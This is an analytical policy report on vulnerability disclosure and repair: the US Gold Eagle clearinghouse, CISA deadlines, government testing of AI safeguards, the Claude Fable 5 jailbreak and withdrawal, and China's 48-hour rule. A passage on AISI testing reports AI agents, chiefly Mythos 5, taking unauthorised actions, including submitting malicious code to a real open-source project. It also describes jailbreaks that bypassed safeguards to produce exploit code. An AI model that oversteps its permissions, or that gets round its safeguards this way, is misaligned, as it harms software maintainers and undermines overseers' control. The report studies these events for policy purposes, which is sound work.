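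Faster reporting does little to help when maintainers receive more valid reports than they can fix. Suppose the maintainers of a widely used program receive 100 valid reports a month and can fix 20. Their backlog grows by 80 a month, whether each report takes a day to reach them or a week. Gold Eagle could make a large difference by telling them which 20 to fix. If attackers would use only five of the 100 flaws, a perfect ranking would let maintainers fix all five, compared with an average of one if they chose at random.

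The government tracks which industries criminals are attacking and what foreign governments are trying to spy on or sabotage. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could use this information to advise maintainers on which flaws to fix first. No ranking would be perfect, and the reasons behind this one may be classified. A maintainer would then have to drop other work because an official said a flaw was urgent, without learning why.

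Experts disagree about how much help people need with validation. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that this concern was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Anthropic still finds that human checking is the bottleneck in its own programme. Both can be right, since reviewers can lack the time to confirm findings even when most are real. Gold Eagle would relieve that shortage only if it brought in more reviewers or avoided repeating their work.

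The clearinghouse could also help after a patch exists. Companies often don't know which open-source components are in the products they buy, so they may not realise a patch concerns them. Users sometimes write their own fixes for old versions that maintainers no longer support, and the clearinghouse could tell others about these fixes. Some industrial equipment can't be patched, and its operators need to know what else they can do, such as disconnecting it from the internet. Lorenc thought giving such advice was an important job for government. The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed liked this part of the plan best.

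### Repair deadlines for federal agencies

The US government has much more control over its own computers. CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers are already using, and orders federal civilian agencies to fix them by set dates. The Record reported that in May 2026 CISA added a form for researchers and suppliers to nominate flaws for the catalogue.

Executive Order 14409 also told CISA to issue new directives to protect civilian agencies. One of them, BOD 26-04, requires agencies to prioritize flaws by real-world risk, according to Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*. SC Media reported that CISA's revised deadlines start at three days for high-risk flaws. As part of the same change, CISA ended its weekly summary of new vulnerabilities on 28 September. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups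 as part of shift to prioritization approach*, links this to the agency's wish to help companies sort through a very large number of reports.

There is little good evidence on whether these deadlines speed up repair. In *How teams can patch faster when a bug gets added to CISA's KEV* (September 2026), Hogue-Spears wrote that repair rates for flaws in the catalogue were low. But low rates would not prove that the deadlines fail, since the rates might have been even lower without them. If organisations fixed flaws in the catalogue faster than other flaws, that would not prove much either, because people hurry to fix flaws that attackers are using, even when CISA sets no date.

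A fairer test would compare how quickly federal agencies and similar private organisations installed patches for the same flaws, before and after CISA changed the deadlines. Private companies could serve as a comparison group because the directives generally do not bind them, but the comparison would be imperfect because some follow the catalogue voluntarily.

A patching deadline cannot protect agencies before a patch exists, even if every agency meets it. The security firm Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches came seven days after exploits on average, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For a flaw with that delay, an agency that used to install patches 30 days after release and now installs them within three would cut its exposure from 37 days to at most ten. Removing the first seven days would require an earlier report or a faster patch.

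Very short deadlines also leave less time to test whether a patch breaks anything. An office can probably tolerate a faulty update to its word processor, but a hospital or a power station may not be able to. This is another reason to reserve three-day deadlines for flaws that attackers are using or are likely to use soon.

### The experts' doubts and the government's reply

In August 2026 several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle would have only a limited effect. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it and thought private companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat had started a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation had started Akrites, and Chainguard Athena. Noah Ringler, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, asked why the government had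 not put more money into existing arrangements.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, was more positive. She thought a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". But she expected little from trying to coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world would keep searching whatever they liked. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

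CISA replied in its August statement that Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts rather than replacing them. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said that local governments and other small operators often lack the resources to find flaws themselves. This is a reasonable answer to Stamos, because a small water utility may not belong to any of the private projects that a large technology company can join, and none of those projects has a duty to look after it.

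The doubts about staffing are harder to answer. Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have enough money for the analysts a programme of this size would need, and reports could wait weeks or months for attention. The Software Engineering Institute's Paul Ruggiero said automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. This should help with duplicates and obvious errors, but people still have to persuade a reluctant supplier or settle a dispute about publication. For example, ten analysts who each opened two cases a week would open about 1,000 a year, a fifth of the flaws Anthropic alone had reported by early November.

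Most flaws, however, do not need government involvement. Anthropic sent its reports directly to maintainers, and Lorenc expected nearly everyone to keep doing the same, using the clearinghouse only when a flaw needed national coordination. Gold Eagle could manage with a modest staff if it handled only those flaws, but it would then reduce average repair times much less than the White House has implied.

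CISA has had staffing problems of its own. Stamos argued that Congress had already given it the job of coordinating warnings about flaws, but that Trump had then hollowed out the agency, closed one of its main channels for working with companies and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos wanted the government to rehire staff and rebuild those relationships. CISA also has no seat on the White House AI task force, although it does much of the practical work on AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference that August, which is sensible advice for companies and also necessary at CISA because it has too few people.

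The choice of the Treasury to lead Gold Eagle surprised several of the experts. Large banks, which the Treasury knows well, were among the first to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. But researchers and suppliers have worked with CERT/CC for decades, and Moussouris pointed out that the Treasury had neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate disclosure. The Treasury's leadership may matter less now that CISA handles the cases. According to SC Media, though, the administration did not say at first which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, and companies need to know that to report urgent flaws.

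### One store of unrepaired flaws

A successful clearinghouse would hold details of many dangerous, unfixed flaws. Luta Security warned in July that attackers would have little reason to break into a thousand organisations if they could get everything from one. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about collecting sensitive data in federal systems.

Gold Eagle would have to be considerably more secure than the organisations that report to it, because one break-in could expose every flaw it holds. Suppose 1,000 organisations each hold one serious flaw, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in within a year. On average, ten flaws leak. If a single clearinghouse holds all 1,000 flaws and has the same 1 per cent chance of a break-in, the average is still ten, but a break-in leaks all 1,000 at once. Maintainers can rush out ten emergency patches but not 1,000, and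 the companies using the software could not install that many quickly either.

The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the working exploit once the maintainers have the report, and keeping only a short description, which may be enough to recognise duplicates. The repair would then be harder to test later, unless the maintainers kept a copy of the exploit.

The NSA's involvement raises a different worry. The agency also spies on foreign computers, so the government might keep some flaws secret for that purpose. The existing exemption from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for flaws reported to CISA, which predates Gold Eagle, should cover the Gold Eagle reports that become CISA cases. But under the order, the clearinghouse must also discover flaws, and those that government staff find with an AI model may not count as reported to CISA. The government could settle this by extending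 the exemption to every flaw the clearinghouse receives or finds.

### Legal protection for companies that report

A company that tells the government about an unrepaired flaw in its product risks lawsuits from customers, questions from regulators, and Freedom of Information Act requests from journalists. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to K&L Gates, when companies share threat information under the act's conditions, they are protected from liability and antitrust claims, the information is exempt from freedom of information requests, and sharing a document does not waive legal privilege over it. The act also covers companies that apply defensive measures, which Wiley thinks will matter to those installing fixes from Gold Eagle.

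A report to Gold Eagle may not meet the conditions. K&L Gates warned in July that a report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing with the federal government, and that the reporting company might have to use a designated federal process. CISA's switch to its own platform probably reduces the first problem, but does not settle whether the company must use a designated process. Owners of critical infrastructure can also apply to a separate programme that protects information about their systems by limiting its public release and its use by regulators.

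The act has also become unreliable. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it through several short extensions, with further brief gaps between them. When Gold Eagle opened, the act was due to expire in less than three months, on 30 September 2026. A senior official told reporters at the launch that without the act the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Renewing it for a few months at a time still leaves a problem, because a company that sets up a reporting process needs to know that the protection will exist when it finds its next flaw.

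If the act were not in force, companies could still report flaws, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise against it. Wiley suggested that the government could offer participants some protection by contract. A contract can bind the agencies that sign it, but it cannot stop a customer from suing or create a new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies would be especially reluctant to report a flaw that had no fix yet. Early warning would be most useful for those flaws.

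Individual researchers have weaker protection. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. K&L Gates stresses that this is only a policy, which any administration can change, and that it does not stop private lawsuits or prosecutions under state law. Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This poses little risk to a researcher who runs a model on a copy of open-source code at home, but more to one who points the same model at a company's live website without permission.

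### What Gold Eagle would need to publish

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, how many its participants have fixed, or how long the fixes took. In August, Moussouris advised the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Luta Security's list of measures includes the share of flaws fixed, the time to a patch and how often old bugs come back, all measured before and after a new programme starts.

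A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead. AI models are finding more flaws every month, so repair times might get longer even if Gold Eagle was helping. They might also look shorter if the clearinghouse accepted only urgent flaws, which maintainers tend to fix first. A better comparison would use flaws of similar severity in similar projects, some sent through Gold Eagle and others directly to the maintainers. For less urgent reports, officials could also choose at random which ones get extra engineering help.

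VINCE-NT's case statistics may already contain much of the necessary data, although CISA describes them as a tool for its own staff. If they showed that suppliers learned of flaws sooner but took as long as before to release patches, Gold Eagle would have sped up reporting but left most of the exposure window unchanged.

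## Government testers with a direct line to developers, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software. The United States and Britain have a more direct route for reporting flaws in AI models. Each has a government institute that tests models under agreements with their developers and reports its findings to the developers' engineers. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British one is AISI, which also helped write the advice on safeguard bypasses.

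In June 2026, after officials heard of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide for 19 days. CAISI is part of the same department, so developers that work with CAISI are dealing with a department that can also take their products off the market.

### What the agreements allow

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency. CAISI has since renegotiated both. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI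 National Security Testing*.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then check whether the model has dangerous capabilities and separately test the safeguards to find flaws in the AI system. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

Little is publicly known about the confidentiality terms of these arrangements. NIST's announcement includes no deadline for repairs, no date for publishing a flaw and no limit on what the rest of the Commerce Department may do with a finding. AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and safeguard details, but it leaves the companies to describe what it found.

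### Flaws reported in 2025

Both companies published such accounts on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest repair time. In July CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and browse websites on a person's behalf. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them. Its staff then combined them with a weakness in the agent's behaviour, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

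CAISI had specialists in conventional security and in language models on one team. The language model specialists might never have found the two flaws on their own, and the security specialists might have dismissed them as harmless. People at OpenAI were expecting CAISI's report, which almost eliminated the first two delays in the exposure window, reaching the right party and validating the report. OpenAI does not mention whether CAISI tested the repair.

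AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and more thorough. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks that could get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a version, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

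AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports this way. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. It does not say how long any single flaw took to fix. OpenAI says that by the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

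*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's jailbreak filters, before and after the models were released, and were in daily contact with the company during critical phases. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After they found one universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards against the whole class of attack, because a patch for that jailbreak alone would have left similar ones working. Anthropic was still using another, more recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account. The account gives no repair times either.

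When testers find a flaw in a prototype and the developer fixes it before release, the public is never exposed to it. No channel for reporting flaws in released products can achieve that. But the evidence comes from companies describing work that went well. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither the company nor the institute would have had to publish that a developer had disputed a finding or left a flaw unrepaired for months.

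### Universal jailbreaks in 2026

UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says AISI had found by December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that people could still get past those of every system it tested. The following month, Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), AISI developed a stronger method of attack in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

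AISI also tested Fable 5. According to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's documentation, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked only for a limited range of requests, and CNAS does not call it universal.

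These times show how quickly specialists can succeed, but most criminals may take much longer. The times also show that a successful jailbreak alone is not enough reason to withdraw a model, because no leading model would then stay on sale.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier.

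Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

How this reached the government is less certain. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration, which worried that China might gain access to the model. The host of the podcast ChinaTalk said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the administration on Thursday 11 June. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It is not clear whether Amazon told Anthropic first.

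The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. On this account, officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

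If the source is right, Anthropic received a demand for a fix before it had the information to make one. Ninety minutes might be enough to switch off a model, but not to reproduce an unfamiliar jailbreak, train a filter against it and check that the filter works.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, the department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

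Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to the Harvard Law Review, it was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence. In this case, the licence was for giving foreigners access to the models. Rozenshtein explains that such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and that the government had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. No government had used export controls in this way to restrict access to an AI model before. It is also unsettled whether someone abroad who queries a model on an American server has received an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

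### How serious the jailbreak was

Unnamed officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. The government does not appear to have published evidence for either claim.

Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent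 it sets*.

This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, if Amazon's report contained everything that worried the government. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic called the behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but the list of uses it published in July includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters are meant to block. The exploit code therefore looks like a real failure of the safeguards, with minor consequences.

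The quarrel also extended beyond the jailbreak. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This gave other developers reason to wonder whether the same jailbreak would have had the same result for them, although it does not prove that officials acted out of hostility.

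### What changed before the model returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, it allowed access for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use the model again from 1 July.

In between, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter against the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It gives no figure for variations on the technique. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested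 the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI holds that view of the old safeguards, it is unclear why its parent department had to withdraw the model.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government "quickly" when it identifies significant jailbreaks, but did not specify a number of hours. It will let officials test the safeguards it builds in response, and it will take part in the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle. Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate on future models and report malicious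 activity.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds the scores.

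| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to an attacker's existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
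| How easily can someone obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the answer to the first question is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for instance, the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before anyone knew of it would have scored high, but one that leads a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall without any repair, because other tools have improved. It can also rise if a confidential report leaks.

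Amazon's jailbreak would probably score CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, since other models could do the same work, but near the top of the scale on the government's. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen what they disagreed about, but somebody would still have had to run the jailbreak on other models to find out who was right. Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a high score, published that comparison itself.

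CNAS proposed giving that job to the government. CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process that took in jailbreak reports, reproduced the jailbreaks, tried variations on other companies' models and judged how serious they were. They would then decide who needed to know and when publication was safe. CNAS's criteria cover any kind of harm, while the CJS scale covers only hacking. They also include whether a jailbreak still works when the model acts as an agent over a long task, which Anthropic's four criteria leave out. CAISI already had the testing agreement and the technical staff to check Amazon's claim. Comparing the same few vulnerabilities across eight models might have taken days, but officials could then have seen the results before deciding on the order.

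### Whether the threat of a shutdown speeds repair

The documented cases differ in who found the flaw and in how much the public knows about the repair.

| Case | Found by | Time to repair | Tested again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Within one business day | OpenAI does not mention it |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | AISI | No figure for single flaws | Yes, in repeated rounds |
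| Anthropic's jailbreak filters, to September 2025 | CAISI and AISI | No figure | Both institutes tested several versions |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon | At most 18 days after the order | CAISI tested the new safeguards |

The fastest repair happened without an order, but this is weak evidence about whether orders work. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were partly conventional software bugs, which can often be fixed quickly, while fixing Fable 5 required training a new filter. Some of the 18 days were also spent on negotiation, so Anthropic may have had the filter ready earlier.

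There is still a serious case for sending reports to a body that can shut a product down. Withdrawing a hosted model cuts off access to it, so the danger ends within hours, however long the repair takes. The threat of withdrawal also changes a company's priorities, while an institute that can only send reports cannot make a developer act on them. Anthropic regarded Amazon's jailbreak as minor and, without the order, might reasonably have put other work first. After the order it built a filter, promised to monitor reports day and night, and opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks to everyone, a change that Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to government pressure.

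The same order may have made this repair harder. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department exempted those employees two weeks later. The order also cut off the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software. If Anthropic is right that other models could do what the jailbreak unlocked, the order did little to hinder attackers in those two weeks while depriving defenders of one of their best tools.

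Companies may also become more reluctant to report jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks each jailbreak it reports to the government has a 5 per cent chance of causing a shutdown as long as Fable 5's. It would then expect to lose almost a full day of business per report, or 38 days a year if it reported 40 jailbreaks. It would do better to fix minor jailbreaks quietly, or to look for fewer of them. It might also stop giving government testers the unprotected models and internal documents that made the work of 2025 so productive.

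A company that stays silent about a jailbreak risks having someone else report it, as Amazon did. If the company has already told the government and begun a repair, it is in a much better position when that happens. But a competitor could also use a report to the right official to get a rival's model taken off the market before anyone has checked the claim. There is no evidence that Amazon had such a motive, and as an investor in Anthropic it had reasons not to want a shutdown.

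So far, developers have responded by cooperating more closely with the US government. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat behind such requests. The R Street Institute called the order the mandatory approval system that Executive Order 14409 had expressly ruled out. Cooperation under pressure may get models tested earlier, but it does not show whether companies are volunteering their worst findings, and a company that stopped would not announce it.

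A threat works best when a company knows what will trigger it. The administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer cannot tell from the public information whether a minor jailbreak is safe to report.

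A fixed order of steps would reduce the fear of reporting and keep most of the pressure on developers. CAISI could send a confirmed jailbreak to the developer with a repair deadline based on its severity. It would only refer the case to officials with the power to restrict the model if the developer missed the deadline or the danger was too great to wait. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Either approach would require the government to show its evidence to outsiders.

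### Access that depends on goodwill

Voluntary access can end even when the tester has no power to shut anything down. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that only selected American organisations could use the new model and that the reason for the change was unclear. American restrictions are one possible explanation. AISI can still look for flaws after release, but by then people can already use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model.

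A problem in AISI's own testing may also have played a part. Weeks earlier, in 10 of 122 test runs, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, but a reviewer rejected it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. OpenAI says that when AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers in tests of OpenAI models on 28 July, AISI contained the activity within about an hour and shared the details. A government that tests models without safeguards has to contain the models as well as keep the reports secret.

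### Those without an agreement

The direct line connects a government institute only with developers that have signed up. By May 2026 CAISI had announced agreements with five companies. These did not include Meta or the makers of Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7, which an American export order cannot withdraw from the market. If a jailbreak works on several models, a developer outside the group may hear of it late or not at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information with each other, but this does not help non-members.

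Independent researchers have no agreement to work under either. Amazon could apparently get the administration's attention within two days of Fable 5's release, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when reporting evidence that xAI's model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. xAI now has an agreement that gives CAISI access to its models, but the agreement doesn't give outside researchers the right to have a report checked. The permanent intake process that CNAS proposed could close this gap if it accepted reports from anyone. Researchers would then need legal protections, which they already lack when they report to companies, and would have to accept that a report meant to get a flaw fixed might lead to the model's withdrawal.

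## China's 48-hour reporting rule and the risk that a state exploits what it learns

American companies can mostly choose whether to tell the government about a flaw, but since 1 September 2021 companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. Researchers who study Chinese hacking believe that the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, also sees many of these reports and uses some of them to break into computers.

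### What companies and researchers must do

MIIT issued the regulation with the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), companies that make software or hardware must give people a way to report flaws, keep records of the reports for at least six months, and make repairs promptly. They must also warn the supplier of any faulty component, tell customers who need to act, and file the flaw on MIIT's platform within two days.

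According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the filing includes the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. MIIT passes this information to a police notification centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's emergency response team for computer networks.

Lawyers disagree about who has to meet the deadline. Duan and Xie apply it only to the product's maker. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, extends it to companies that operate networks. A hospital that found a flaw in software it had bought would have to report it under the second reading but not the first.

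Independent researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, unless they assess the risk jointly with the maker and report to the two ministries, which then handle publication. They may not exaggerate the danger or release attack tools, and they need police approval to publish during major national events. They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Firefox can tell Mozilla but not CERT/CC, so the rule cuts foreign coordinators out of cases that involve many suppliers.

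A maker that refuses to comply, or causes serious harm by not complying, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $70,000). The manager responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. Researchers and reporting platforms risk smaller fines, but officials can also close their websites or revoke their business licences.

For a large company, losing the government's favour may matter more than a fine. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell vulnerability and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. MIIT then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told the ministry. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, takes this as a sign that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code. But the ministry did not fine Alibaba under the regulation, so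 the case is better evidence of what officials expect than of what the law requires.

### Flaws in AI products

The regulation covers software, so it should apply to an ordinary bug in a chatbot's website or in an AI agent. It is less clear whether the regulation covers jailbreaks. In December 2025, a research institute working under MIIT's guidance opened a database for flaws in AI products. Zhitong Finance (2025) reported that the institute would collect and verify flaws and urge makers to fix them, but did not specify whether companies had to report flaws to it or whether jailbreaks counted.

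China's other recent rules on AI deal more with incidents. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that support AI and expand enforcement took effect in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. Chambers explains that a company whose model generates illegal content must immediately stop the model from generating it and fix the problem, for example by retraining the model. Illegal content in China includes some political speech, so a jailbreak that gets a model to discuss a banned subject could trigger this duty, although few foreign researchers would call such a jailbreak a safety problem.

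Cary and Del Rosso describe the 48-hour rule as applying to companies that do business in China, so an American AI developer with no business there probably has no duty to report. The rule matters more for Chinese open-weight models, because people abroad also run them. If such a model comes with faulty software, the Chinese government could learn of the flaw within 48 hours, while foreign users would have to wait for the developer to warn them.

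### Whether the reports reach Chinese intelligence

Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to MIIT's database, so Cary and Del Rosso studied it through regulations, membership lists, annual reports, procurement records and a public user guide. They found that CNCERT/CC shares reports with partner organisations through its own database. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

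This is good evidence that the ministry's spies can get access to the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them for attacks. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack. The partners also have a defensive reason to see the reports, since they are supposed to build the information into security products.

Flaws can also reach the intelligence ministry more directly. The regulation encourages people to report them voluntarily to several databases, one of which, CNNVD, belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center. A former director of that centre was also a senior official in the 13th Bureau, according to The New York Times' *What Salt Typhoon Shows About the Cyber Power of China's Spy Agency*. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 security companies had agreed to supply CNNVD with flaws. Companies in the top tier must submit at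 least 35 a year, five of them critical. The minimums for all tiers add up to at least 1,955 flaws a year, though the number actually submitted may differ.

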